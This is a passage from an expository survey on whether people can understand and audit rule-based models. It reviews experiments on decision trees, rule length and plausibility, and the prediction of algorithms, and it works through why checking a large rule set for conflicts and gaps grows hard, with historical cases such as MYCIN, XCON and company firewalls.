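If Lipton was right to separate the work needed for one prediction from the total size of a model, adding rules should hurt some tasks much more than others. The best test of this is a study of decision trees, *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016), which gave 69 people in Slovenia and Croatia questions about trees with 3 to 11 end points. Fifty-two of them, including 19 experts with doctorates in data mining and 26 students, completed all 98 questions. The trees sorted animals into groups such as mammals, birds and fish, so everyone knew the subject.

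When people used a tree to classify an animal, the depth of the relevant end point mattered most. Moving that end point further down the tree significantly increased the time they took in 13 of 18 comparisons. The total number of end points had a weaker effect, and only when the question was not trivial. A person who follows one path doesn't have to look at the others, so the tree can grow elsewhere without making the question much harder.

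Another task required people to look across the tree. They had to find the unusual property of some members of a group, such as birds that can't fly, by spotting that the tree put most birds at one end point and a few at another. Piltaver and colleagues call this the "discover" task. The share of correct answers was:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% |
| Check a statement against the tree | 96.0% |
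| Work out what would have to change for a different classification | 87.7% |
| Discover an unusual property | 72.8% |

Experts got 89% of the discover questions right and students 64%, although the two groups did equally well at checking statements. Piltaver and colleagues conclude that the number of end points mattered more in the discover task than in the others because people had to scan the whole tree.

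Of all the tasks in these experiments, this one is closest to finding something like the asthma rule, but it was much easier than a real audit. Participants knew from the question which group of animals to consider and that there was something unusual to find, and the facts involved are ones everyone learns at school. An auditor may not know whether there is anything to find. The result comes from only eight questions on four trees, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other material. But more than a quarter of the answers were wrong on trees with at most 11 end points, which makes it hard to be optimistic about 200.

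The survey also asked people to compare pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 meant equally easy to understand and 3 meant that one was much easier. They preferred a tree with 4 end points to one with 10 by an average of 1.9. They preferred a diagram to a plain-text version of the same tree by 2.3, and meaningful names to meaningless ones by 1.5. They preferred branches arranged with short paths on the left and long ones on the right by only about 0.6. These ratings are opinions rather than test scores, and the participants had used that style of diagram throughout the survey. Still, a designer who cuts a model from ten rules to four but presents it badly may lose most of the benefit.

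Readers also took longer and made more mistakes when checking a statement that contained a "not", and this effect was larger than that of any change to the tree's structure. This may help explain why Lakkaraju's students did so badly with rule lists, where the reader has to supply at least one "not" for every rule after the first.

### A simulated reader

Most of these experiments measure how well people perform but not how they reach their answers. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tried to study both. They asked 24 students to think aloud while using decision trees and weighted sums, then tested 340 people online. They excluded another 300 who failed questions about how to read the screen, so the analysis again left out nearly half of the volunteers.

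The participants had to predict how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms from six features. For help, they had a small decision tree, a set of weights, or sometimes one and sometimes the other. The tree or weights agreed with the network on 90% of the questions, so a person who followed them perfectly would score 90%. People could see the explanation on some questions and had to remember it on others.

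When people could see the tree, they got 79% of the mushroom questions and 75% of the wine questions right. From memory they got 64% right on both, where guessing would give 50%. People who had learned the weights did about equally well with or without them on the screen. But when the explanation was visible, people using weights scored 66% on mushrooms, well below those using a tree. Bin Rawshan and colleagues think trees suited the mushrooms because the features affected the answer less linearly.

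Some participants had trees two questions deep, with at most four end points, and others had trees three deep, with at most eight. Depth made no significant difference. But the depths differed by only one question, and the researchers had set a minimum of only 20 people per condition, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

What-if questions were hard again. On the wine data, people given trees managed to change the neural network's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 44% for people given weights. This was partly because the tree's thresholds did not match the network's well, so a person could read the tree correctly, move a wine across a threshold, and still not change the network's answer. This is a risk whenever the rules describe another model instead of making the decisions themselves.

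Bin Rawshan and colleagues then built a computer model of the reader, called CoXAM. It stores each piece of an explanation as a separate memory, which is easier to recall if the reader has used it often or recently. To follow a tree from memory, the simulated reader has to recall three things at each question (which feature to check, the threshold, and where each branch leads) and then the decision at the end. That makes seven memories for a path with two questions and ten for a path with three. If the reader had a 95% chance of recalling each memory correctly, it would get the whole path right about 70% of the time with two questions and 60% with three. With the tree on the screen, the reader can look up each piece instead, and the researchers assume each lookup takes about a second.

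The simulated reader also chooses between different ways of answering, according to

value = chance of being right − γ × expected time,

where γ is how much accuracy the reader will give up to save a second. In these terms, Lage and colleagues' instruction to put accuracy first asked people to use a small γ. A tired or overworked reviewer would have a large one, and would take more shortcuts. The model suggests that shortcuts were common. It attributes about 43% of the what-if answers from people with trees to simply repeating a change they had made before, which was the quickest method and the least accurate.

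After the researchers tuned it to each participant, CoXAM reproduced average scores to within about two percentage points for prediction and about five and a half for what-if questions. This is a good fit, but the model had already used these participants' answers. It also covers only trees and weights so far, so it can't yet predict how long someone would take to search 200 separate rules. Bin Rawshan and colleagues say they could convert a rule set into a form the model can handle, but that this would ignore differences in how people read the two forms.

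### Finding a wrong rule in a large set

The models in these experiments were small. Lage and colleagues stopped at ten lines, Piltaver and colleagues at 11 end points, and Lakkaraju and colleagues used at most 12 rules. The smallest of the pneumonia rule models had 90 rules. Most questions also concerned one case at a time, and many participants were lay people with a few minutes of training from the researchers.

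Lage and colleagues acknowledge that their results still need to be connected to practical tasks such as finding errors. They also suggest that future studies could save money by using only simulation questions, since longer rule sets and extra concepts had similar effects in all three of their tasks. That might work for studying how people use a model on individual cases, but it would be a mistake for studying audits, because Piltaver and colleagues found that the size of a tree mattered most in the task that required people to search all of it.

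A more direct experiment would hide a harmful rule, like the one about asthma, in sets of 10, 100 and 400 rules. Doctors or loan officers would have a fixed time to look for it, and the researchers would count how often they missed it and how many sound rules they wrongly rejected. If reviewers judge each rule separately, the time they need might grow in proportion to the number of rules. If they get bored, or start to assume that the next rule is fine because the last 50 were, they would miss the harmful rule more often in larger sets, even with the same time per rule.

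The existing experiments can't distinguish these possibilities, partly because the researchers tried to avoid fatigue. Narayanan and colleagues asked each person only 10 or 12 questions, whereas reading one of the larger pneumonia models could take hours.

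## Can a longer rule be easier to understand?

In most of these experiments, larger models slowed people down or caused mistakes. Many designers of learning programs use size as their only measure of interpretability, assuming that fewer rules and conditions always make a model easier to understand. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) doubt that people always understand the shorter of two equally good rules better. They accept that a learning program needs some preference for short models, because without one it could turn each past case into its own rule.

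One of their examples uses records of 8,124 mushrooms from a field guide. Two versions of a learning program each produced a rule list for recognising the poisonous ones. Both lists match all 3,916 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones:

| | List with short rules | List with long rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 11 | 7 |
| Total conditions | 13 | 35 |
| First rule: poisonous if | foul smell | white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring, and silky stalk above the ring |
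| Mushrooms that the first rule matches | 2,160 | 2,192 |

A cap of ten rules would allow only the list with long rules, and a cap of 20 conditions would allow only the list with short ones. Fürnkranz and colleagues find the long rules more convincing, although they concede that the short ones may be easier to read. They explain this with a distinction from the computer scientist Ryszard Michalski. A *discriminative* rule gives just enough information to tell one category from the others, such as "if it has a trunk, it is an elephant". A *characteristic* rule lists everything the category's members have in common, so the reader also learns that elephants are large, heavy and grey, with tusks and big ears.

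Earlier studies had also found people who preferred larger models. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 1993 study by Kononenko in which medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short. The experts preferred a model that showed a weight for every feature, sorted into evidence for and against the diagnosis. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 100 students to compare pairs of models. The students found larger models more understandable for data about labour, which they probably knew something about, but preferred smaller ones for data about contact lenses, which they probably knew less about. Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that extra steps can help a reader who knows the subject and confuse one who does not.

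However, the study's wording is contradictory. *Towards Interpretable Rule Learning*, a later talk by Fürnkranz, quotes a passage from the study that reports a negative correlation between model size and understandability but concludes that larger models are more understandable. The difference between the two data sets is more informative than any overall correlation.

Freitas (2014) compared several kinds of model in a position paper and objected to judging them by size alone. For example, a bank model that refuses everyone needs only a default rule with no conditions. It is as short as a model can be, but nobody would accept it as an explanation of who deserves a loan. Size also doesn't measure whether a rule makes sense, since "if income is below 20,000, refuse" and "if income is above 20,000, refuse" are equally long. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite work by Pazzani and others that found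 experts more readily accept rules whose conditions point in the expected direction.

### Which rule do people believe?

To test the assumption about shortness, Fürnkranz and colleagues paid people on a crowdsourcing website seven cents per comparison to choose the more plausible of two rules. One rule in each pair was longer, but both matched a similar number of cases and were about equally accurate. The rules concerned poisonous mushrooms, the quality of living in cities, deaths in traffic accidents, and film ratings. People answered on a five-point scale, from strongly preferring one rule to strongly preferring the other.

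The table gives the correlation between a rule's extra length and people's preference for it. A value of 1 means preference always rose with length, −1 means it always fell, and 0 means there was no relation. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Subject | Pairs of rules | Judgments | Correlation | Correlation after a test on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37* | 0.28* |
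| Cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20* | −0.03 |
| Traffic | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | – |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | – |

People did not prefer the shorter rule in any of the four subjects, and in two they leaned towards the longer one. The strongest result was for mushrooms, the subject with the fewest rules. Its 250 judgments covered only ten pairs, so a few odd rules could have had a large effect. The whole project collected 2,958 judgments from 390 people, but 902 were ratings of single features or conditions rather than comparisons of rules.

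### Why extra conditions can be persuasive

One possible cause is the *conjunction fallacy*, in which people judge a combination of two things to be more probable than one of them alone. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1983), people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. About 85% judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller.

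Linda can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Suppose 1,000 women fit her description, 20 of them are bank tellers, and 15 of those 20 are active feminists. The chance that Linda is a bank teller is then 2%, and the chance that she is a feminist bank teller is 1.5%. Even if all 20 were feminists, the two chances would only be equal. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people make this mistake because they judge probability by resemblance, and the added detail makes the answer sound more like Linda.

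The analogy with rules is imperfect, because an extra condition can't increase the number of cases that a rule matches, but it can make the rule right more often about the cases that remain. A loan officer who trusts "steady job and guarantor" more than "steady job" may be correct. The preference is a mistake only if the extra condition doesn't make the rule more accurate, as was roughly true of the pairs in this experiment.

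People may also misread the word "and". If someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, the guests include friends who are not colleagues. A reader who takes "and" this way in a rule will think each added condition brings in more cases, when it removes some. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the comparison with an entrance test that included rules with contradictory conditions, which no case could match. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and shrank for mushrooms. But the share of people who failed also rose, from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Those who remained may have been more careful in general, so it's hard to say how much of the change came from understanding "and".

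Another experiment showed people how many films each film-rating rule matched and how often the rule was right. In one pair, the shorter rule was right about 518 of 995 films, or 52%, and the longer one about 29 of 55, or 53%. Chance could easily move the 53% by ten percentage points, so the longer rule's lead is meaningless. Across all the pairs, people favoured rules with a higher percentage and almost entirely ignored how many films it was based on. Long rules tend to match fewer cases and fit them more closely, so a reviewer with this habit will tend to overrate them.

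The most worrying result for audits is that one convincing condition can apparently be enough to make people prefer a rule, whatever its other conditions are. A longer rule has more chances to include such a condition. Fürnkranz and colleagues had other people rate how relevant each feature or condition seemed, then checked which ratings predicted the choice between rules. For mushrooms, the rating of a rule's most relevant feature had a correlation of 0.27 with people's preference, while the average rating of all its features had a slightly negative correlation.

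They also tested whether people prefer rules that mention well-known things. They used links between Wikipedia articles to estimate how well known each condition was, and found no significant effect.

### Plausible rules and checkable rules

These results need not contradict the experiments in which longer models slowed people down, because the researchers measured different things. Fürnkranz and colleagues call one model more *comprehensible* than another if people make fewer mistakes applying it to new cases. It is more *justifiable* if it conflicts with less of what the user already knows, and more *plausible* if the user is more likely to accept it. Someone could find a five-condition rule more plausible than a one-condition rule and still take longer to apply it.

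An auditor also needs to be able to find out whether the rule is wrong, and the survey did not measure that. Fürnkranz and colleagues told participants that they did not have to check whether the rules were correct, and deliberately chose topics in which ordinary people could follow a rule but not judge its validity. None of the participants took part as experts. Their preferences are therefore first impressions, and a doctor with time to look things up might have different ones.

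Still, a first impression can decide whether a busy reviewer stops to investigate. Suppose the pneumonia program had produced this rule: if asthma = yes, age is under 50, blood pressure = normal and temperature = normal, the risk is low. The last three conditions are good reasons to expect a patient to survive, and a reader could easily accept the rule because of them. The longer rule is therefore more plausible than a rule about asthma alone, and its error is harder to notice.

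Extra information can also help a reviewer. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a method by Gamberger and Lavrač that adds "supporting factors" to a rule. These are facts outside the rule's conditions that differ sharply between the groups it separates. Medical experts found rules more plausible with these factors. For the asthma rule, a useful factor would have been the intensive care that most of the asthma patients received. But the builder can print such facts beside a short rule. Making them conditions would change which patients the rule matches.

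So people's preference for longer rules is a poor reason to give an auditor longer rules. It may better support showing the auditor what the cases that match a rule have in common, as long as the auditor can tell which of those shared features are conditions of the rule and which are only background.

### When a complicated algorithm is easy to predict

A count of conditions also doesn't show whether together they form an idea the reader already has. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) tested how much such ideas matter in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*. They built 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from Twitter/X and randomly assigned each of 1,250 Americans to one. Participants never saw a description of their algorithm. They studied a feed with highly ranked posts at the top and low-ranked posts at the bottom, then practised on ten pairs of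 posts with feedback. They then predicted which post would rank higher in each of 30 new pairs, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Popowski and colleagues proposed that people can predict an algorithm only if it meets three criteria:

- It is *available* if its concept comes easily to mind. The number of likes appears on every post, while few people would think of looking at the proportion of commas.
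- It is *compact* if people can treat it as one idea, or a single chunk. Writing quality is compact, even though it depends on grammar, clarity and much else. One of the algorithms ranked some posts by writing quality and others by the reverse, depending on how many likes they had, and that is not compact.
- It is *aligned* if a person who applies the concept gets the same answers as the algorithm. Two people may both look for "caring" posts and disagree about which ones are caring, and a person and an algorithm can disagree in the same way.

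Five of the algorithms met all three criteria, and people predicted them correctly 85% of the time on average, compared with 54% for the other 20. The lowest score among the five was 79.6%, and the highest among the other 20 was 61.6%. Meeting only one or two of the criteria made no significant difference.

One of the unpredictable algorithms counted first-person pronouns such as "I" and "we", which anyone could do by hand. Two of the predictable ones used GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, to rate how factual or how well written each post was, and nobody could work through that model's calculations. But people notice good writing without trying, and they rarely notice pronouns. They looked for more familiar explanations instead. Among people whose algorithm ignored likes, views and other signs of popularity, 44% still thought popularity affected the ranking.

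This is good evidence that a short computation is not necessarily easy to understand, but it applies less directly to written rules. A reviewer who reads "rank posts by the number of first-person pronouns" doesn't have to think of the idea, and could predict the algorithm's rankings almost perfectly. How easily an idea comes to mind matters more when the reviewer is trying to work out an overall policy that no rule states, such as the bank's preference for applicants with two out of three good signs.

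The case for alignment also rests partly on how the study was designed. Popowski and colleagues made several algorithms unaligned by randomly swapping some of the posts, so even someone who had guessed the idea behind one of these algorithms would have made mistakes.

### Typical cases and rare errors

The 85% figure comes from easy comparisons. Each pair had one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth, so people never had to judge a borderline case. Some people also succeeded for the wrong reasons. Two participants predicted the pronoun count almost perfectly by ranking posts lower if they were 15 to 17 days old, which happened to work for the posts they saw. Popowski and colleagues point out that finding errors is a different task and often requires knowing how the algorithm works internally.

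Suppose the bank's model follows its two-out-of-three policy except for one faulty rule, which affects 1% of applicants. A reviewer who knows the policy but not the faulty rule will predict 99% of decisions correctly. If the reviewer is tested on 30 randomly chosen applicants, there is a 74% chance that the faulty rule affects none of them. The reviewer would then get a perfect score and could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the model was sound.

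### What should a budget count?

If meaning matters, an interpretability budget should count the ideas a particular reader has to handle, not just the conditions on the page. To measure this, Popowski and colleagues suggest asking people to list what an algorithm might be using, to see whether they name the right concept, and measuring how closely the algorithm's answers match people's own. Fürnkranz and colleagues suggest checking whether a rule's conditions belong together. In their earlier work, people trusted a rule about cities more if it combined two cultural facts than if it combined culture with the number of airlines founded there. They also found that a learning program could favour related conditions without losing much accuracy.

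Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, asked people to rate how well they understood the features in two data sets, one about customers who leave a telephone company and one about physical signs of smoking. They averaged the ratings to give each feature a score from 1 for the clearest to 5 for the most obscure. Their program picked the ten features most useful for prediction and kept the five that people understood best, and the resulting models remained accurate. The researchers have not yet tested whether the explanations help anyone. They recommend collecting ratings from the intended readers, since an explanation for patients should differ from one for doctors.

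A medical term shows why the reader matters. Suppose a hospital uses rules to decide where a woman should give birth after a scan of her baby's heart. One invented rule recommends a hospital with a children's heart surgery unit if the scan shows all four of these:

- a hole between the two lower chambers of the heart
- a narrowed path from the heart to the lungs
- a main artery that sits over the hole
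- a thickened wall in the right lower chamber

Cardiologists know this combination as tetralogy of Fallot, so the rule needs only one condition: tetralogy of Fallot = yes. If ten rules use the same combination, the count changes as follows:

| Version of the ten rules | Conditions to read |
|---|---|
| All four defects in every rule | 40 |
| The term, for a reader who knows it | 10 |
| The term, plus its definition once | 14 |

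Ten is the fair count for a cardiologist applying the rules to one baby. A newcomer also has to read the definition, and the count of 14 leaves out the effort of going back to it. That effort may be why named concepts slowed readers in the experiment by Lage and colleagues. A parent who wants to know why a decision was made may be better off with the four defects written out. As Fürnkranz points out, intermediate concepts make a rule set easier to interpret only if each concept is itself easy to interpret.

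An auditor should read the definition even if the term is familiar. The thickened wall usually develops only after birth, so a cardiologist reading a prenatal scan would diagnose the condition from the other three defects. If the program requires all four, it will miss most of the babies the rule is meant to protect. A cardiologist would probably notice this if the rule listed the defects, but could easily miss it if the rule gave only a term they have used for years. Ratings like those of Rossberg and colleagues would not reveal the problem either, since cardiologists would truthfully say they understand the term. An audit budget should therefore count 14 conditions for these rules, whoever is reading them, and the reviewer should spend part of their time checking that the program's definition matches their own.

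## Why does checking the whole set get harder faster than the rule count rises?

Counting conditions gives an idea of how long a set of rules will take to read, but a whole-set audit also has to catch conflicts between rules, like the one between Rules 3 and 4 over applicant E. A set of n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of rules roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The table assumes that a reviewer takes thirty seconds to read a rule and five seconds to compare two rules:

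| Rules | Pairs | Time to read the rules | Time to compare the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the loan model) | 6 | 2 minutes | 30 seconds |
| 10 | 45 | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 20 | 190 | 10 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 100 | 4,950 | 50 minutes | 7 hours |
| 204 (the average pneumonia model) | 20,706 | 1 hour 42 minutes | 29 hours |
| 5,000 | 12,497,500 | 42 hours | over 8 working years |

On these assumptions, when a set has more than 13 rules, comparing them takes longer than reading them. Five seconds per comparison is a guess, but the threshold would be only somewhat higher for a reviewer who compares rules faster.

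Many pairs are harmless. In the loan model, Rules 1 and 3 both lead to approval and Rules 2 and 4 both lead to refusal, which leaves four pairs with opposite decisions. Three of those can never match the same applicant. Rule 1 applies only to applicants with no missed payment, while Rules 2 and 4 apply only to those with one. Rule 2 applies only to applicants without a guarantor, while Rule 3 applies only to those with one. Only Rules 3 and 4 can conflict. But someone has to check each pair to see that it is harmless, and 100 rules split evenly between approval and refusal would have 2,500 pairs with opposite decisions.

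Layout can make this quicker. Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *Visualizing Rule Sets*, tested a format that gives each feature its own column, so readers can compare two rules by looking down the columns. People answered questions about the rules much faster with this format, and no less accurately. Yuan and colleagues also remark that lists of more than about ten rules can be surprisingly daunting, though they did not measure this.

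Checking pairs is not always enough. In a system like the pneumonia rule learner, which added up the strengths of matching rules, two weak rules could together outweigh a strong one. To find every such case, a reviewer would have to check groups of three or more rules, and 100 rules form 161,700 groups of three.

### Looking for gaps

The number of cases that could fall in a gap depends on the number of features, not on the number of rules. With k yes/no features there are 2^k possible cases, which is eight for the bank's three features, 1,024 for ten, and about a million for 20. If all 41 features of the average pneumonia rule model were yes/no features, there would be about 2.2 trillion cases, and checking one per second would take about 70,000 years.

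A reviewer can't avoid this by adding up how many cases each rule covers. In the loan model, Rules 1, 2 and 4 cover two types of applicant each and Rule 3 covers four. The total is ten, more than the eight types that exist, yet no rule covers applicant H. The total is too high because A, E and F each match two rules. To correct it, the reviewer has to work out exactly which rules overlap and where, which is the same problem as in looking for conflicts.

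### What the tenth rule in a list means

The later rules in a rule list mean more than their text, and the difference tends to grow with every rule above them. Suppose the bank replaces its model with this list:

1. If bankrupt = yes and guarantor = no, refuse.
2. If steady job = yes and missed payment = no, approve.
3. If student = yes and guarantor = yes, approve.
4. If new customer = yes and missed payment = yes, refuse.
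5. If retired = yes and savings = yes, approve.
6. If steady job = no and savings = no, refuse.
7. If other loans = yes and missed payment = yes, refuse.
8. If homeowner = yes and guarantor = yes, approve.
9. If other loans = yes and homeowner = no, refuse.
10. If savings = yes and new customer = no, approve.

Rule 10 looks like a sensible policy of lending to existing customers with savings. But it applies only to people who fail all nine rules above it, and a person fails a two-condition rule by failing either condition. Written out in full, Rule 10 approves an applicant who has savings and is not a new customer, and who also meets all of these requirements:

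- not bankrupt, or has a guarantor
- no steady job, or has missed a payment
- not a student, or has no guarantor
- not a new customer, or has not missed a payment
- not retired, or has no savings
- has a steady job, or has savings
- no other loans, or has not missed a payment
- not a homeowner, or has no guarantor
- no other loans, or is a homeowner

The two conditions have become 20. A careful reader can reduce these to 15, because the fourth and sixth requirements are always true for existing customers with savings, and the fifth reduces to "not retired".

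The second requirement matters most to an auditor. Rule 2 has already approved everyone with a steady job and no missed payment, so everyone Rule 10 approves either has no steady job or has missed a payment. A loan officer who thought the rule was about reliable savers might not have accepted it knowing this. Of the 1,024 possible combinations of the ten features, 256 match the text of Rule 10, but the rule decides only 20 of those 256.

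Editing the list is also risky. If the bank deleted Rule 5, retired people with savings would move down to the later rules, and some of them would be refused under Rule 7 or Rule 9, even though neither rule had changed.

### A hard question even for a computer

Software can compare 12 million pairs of rules quickly, because each comparison only requires looking for contradictory conditions. Finding out whether a rule set leaves any case uncovered is a harder problem, which computer scientists classify as *coNP-complete*.

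"coNP" means that a "no" answer has a short proof. Someone can show that a rule set does not cover every case by pointing to one uncovered case, which anyone can check against the rules in a few minutes. A "yes" answer has no such shortcut in general, since a million covered cases do not show that the next one is covered. "Complete" means that the question is at least as hard as every other question of this type, so a method that answered it quickly for every rule set would also answer all the others quickly. Every known method takes exponentially longer on some rule sets as features are added.

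Most rule sets are easier to check than the worst case, and the loan model shows why. An uncovered applicant must fail all four rules. Rule 3 has only one condition, so the applicant must have no guarantor. Rule 2 then fails only if there is no missed payment, and Rule 1 then fails only if there is no steady job. Rule 4 requires a missed payment, so it fails too. A reader can therefore find applicant H in three short steps, without listing all eight cases.

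If no rule has more than two conditions, a program can always answer the question quickly by following such steps. With three or more conditions per rule, the program may reach a point where no further step follows, and it then has to guess the value of a feature, see where the guess leads, and go back if it fails. In the worst case, the number of guesses doubles with each added feature. Capping the number of conditions per rule can therefore make gaps much easier to find.

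### What software can take over

Programs that check rules for people have existed since 1982. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe described one in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*. It was built for ONCOCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating cancer. The checker looked for redundant, conflicting and missing rules while the researchers were still writing the rule set, and it could do this because the rules had a standard format. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* describes a later program, for the aerospace company Lockheed, that also found unnecessary conditions and circular chains, in which rules depend on each other's conclusions.

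Such checks can work on large sets. *Directed Security Policies* (2014) reports a software analysis of a university department's firewall, which controls what traffic may enter or leave a network. The firewall had about 2,983 rules, but the analysis needed little computing power. It showed that the policy the researchers had computed did not exactly match the firewall's configuration.

The builder can also avoid most of the work by using rules that never overlap. This version of the loan model makes the same decisions as the original:

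| Steady job | Missed payment | Guarantor | Decision | Share of possible cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | either | approve | 1/4 |
| yes | yes | yes | approve | 1/8 |
| yes | yes | no | refuse | 1/8 |
| no | no | yes | approve | 1/8 |
| no | no | no | refuse | 1/8 |
| no | yes | either | refuse | 1/4 |

Each applicant matches exactly one row, so the bank needs no tie-break, and finding gaps takes only addition. The shares add up to 1, so the rules cover every case. If they had added up to 7/8, one case in eight would be missing. Decision trees have the same advantage. However, this takes six rules with 16 conditions instead of four rules with seven.

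This is a strong objection, because the reviewer doesn't have to compare 20,706 pairs by hand if software finds the conflicts and gaps or the form of the rules prevents them. But a program can't determine which of its findings matter. It would report the conflict over E and the gap at H, and someone at the bank would still have to decide whether to lend to them.

Software can also test a set against a stated requirement, such as "never refuse an applicant with two good signs", but only if somebody has thought of the requirement. The asthma rule would have passed a check for conflicts and gaps, and only someone who already suspected the problem would have written a requirement that ruled it out. So the reviewer still has to judge whether each rule is right and whether the set does what its builders intended.

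### Rules without their reasons

MYCIN, which Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to diagnose infections and recommend antibiotics, had a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, used this rule to show that a person can understand every word of a rule and still not know whether it is right. Tetracycline builds up in growing bones and teeth and can permanently blacken the teeth, but MYCIN didn't contain this explanation. A reviewer needs it to judge whether eight is the right age and when to break the rule, for example if a child has a dangerous infection and no other drug will work.

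Clancey ran into this problem while building a program to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. The rules also turned out to hide what their conditions were for. One rule gives evidence for two kinds of bacteria if all five of these conditions hold:

- the infection is meningitis
- only circumstantial evidence is available
- the meningitis is bacterial
- the patient is over 17
- the patient is an alcoholic

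Only the last condition is a medical reason to suspect those bacteria. The first three set the context and control the order in which MYCIN works through the diagnosis. The age condition stops the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. When Clancey set aside conditions like these three, the vast majority of MYCIN's rules had just one condition left. Since all the conditions look alike on the page, a reviewer could easily mistake the age limit for a claim about which bacteria infect adults.

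Asking an expert does not always help. Clancey reports that physicians often could not explain why the rules they believed and followed were correct, or took a long time to offer a tentative reason. A rule like the one about tetracycline takes thirty seconds to read, but checking whether it is right could take an afternoon in a library.

By 1993, when he published *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey had come to see a written justification less as proof that a rule is correct than as a record of why its authors changed an earlier version. He also wrote that, if he could start again, he would challenge medical students to defeat MYCIN with new clinical cases and explain why it failed. Auditors could use the same method to test the rules in combination without having to compare them in pairs, although they could easily miss an error that affects only a few patients.

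### Do the rules do what their builders intended?

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people can judge the combined effect of a set of constraints. Their 62 participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a formal specification of how the blue team could move. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game. For example, a specification might require a blue player to avoid the red players at all times and reach the flag within ten moves. A plan could satisfy this specification and still not win, because winning also requires the player to bring the flag home.

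Participants chose between three answers: the specification guarantees a win, it allows blue to lose, or no plan can satisfy it. On average they got 45% of 30 questions right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random would give 33%. Half of the specifications guaranteed a win, so someone who always gave that answer could expect to get about 50% right.

People were usually right about specifications that guaranteed a win but usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose, which is the more dangerous mistake. Siu and colleagues suggest that many people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. An auditor makes the same mistake by approving a model after it gives sensible decisions for a few typical applicants.

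The thirteen participants who said they were familiar with formal methods (mathematical techniques for writing and checking such specifications) tended to score somewhat higher, but they were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Translating the symbols into English or drawing the specification as a decision tree did not significantly change accuracy, although people liked the English version best.

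The size of the specification made no significant difference either. Participants tended to make slightly more mistakes with more complex specifications, but all of them were short, at 17 to 49 symbols. The experiment suggests that people can fail at this kind of judgment even when the set fits on a page, but it doesn't show that they get worse as the set grows. The 45% may not carry over to loan rules, since participants were new to the task and had to think about whole sequences of moves. But Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that presented formal specifications as interpretable, and none had tested that claim on anyone other than its authors.

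### Large rule sets at work

XCON, a program used by the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), grew for years after it went into service. It checked customers' orders for missing or incompatible parts and worked out where each component should go in the cabinets. According to Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside DEC, the first version had about 750 rules when it arrived from Carnegie Mellon University in 1980. DEC's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before they could maintain it themselves, by which time it had about 1,000 rules. It later grew to 2,500.

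*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules after seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, and DEC was developing a new rule language for its successor. The number of rules had grown about eightfold since 1980, while the number of pairs of rules had grown from about 281,000 to 19 million. Changing half the rules in a year means changing about 12 every working day, so even a perfect audit would have been out of date within a day.

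This history covers only one program, and some of its early trouble had little to do with size. Most of the first maintainers were not experts in AI, and none of them knew the language XCON was written in. XCON is also evidence that a company can benefit from a rule set that nobody could audit by reading. DEC would presumably have discovered a bad configuration when someone tried to assemble the computer, whereas a bank may never learn that it wrongly refused an applicant.

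Wool's first survey of company firewalls covered 37 rule sets, collected in 2000 and 2001, with an average of 144 rules and a maximum of 2,671. *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (Wool, 2009) examined another 84, collected from 2003 to 2005, from two manufacturers' firewalls. The 54 from Check Point firewalls had between 2 and 617 rules, with a median of 79. Wool looked for 36 types of error, all violations of well-established security practice. In 42% of the firewalls, outsiders could reach Microsoft services that many internet worms had exploited, and over 60% had a rule that allowed any type of traffic to any destination.

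Wool measured the complexity of a Check Point firewall by multiplying its rules by its network connections, then adding the number of machines and groups of machines defined for use in the rules. For the other manufacturer, Cisco, he used the length of the configuration file. Across both, the number of error types was roughly

errors ≈ 8 × log₁₀(complexity) − 10.

That gives about 6 types of error at a complexity of 100, 14 at 1,000 and 22 at 10,000, so the number of types grew much more slowly than the complexity. But Wool counted each type once per firewall, however many rules contained it, so the total could never go above 36. The formula therefore doesn't measure how the number of bad rules grew, and it isn't evidence that large sets are easier to keep in order than the arithmetic suggests.

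Wool acknowledges that the sample is also biased. The companies had all bought software to audit their firewalls, in some cases apparently because their rules had become too complex to manage. Larger companies may also run more services and so have more chances to make each type of error. Still, an outsider could spot every error on Wool's list without knowing the company's policy, and the people who managed these firewalls had not fixed them. Wool warns that the real protection may have been worse, since he could not look for rules that were wrong only for a particular company.

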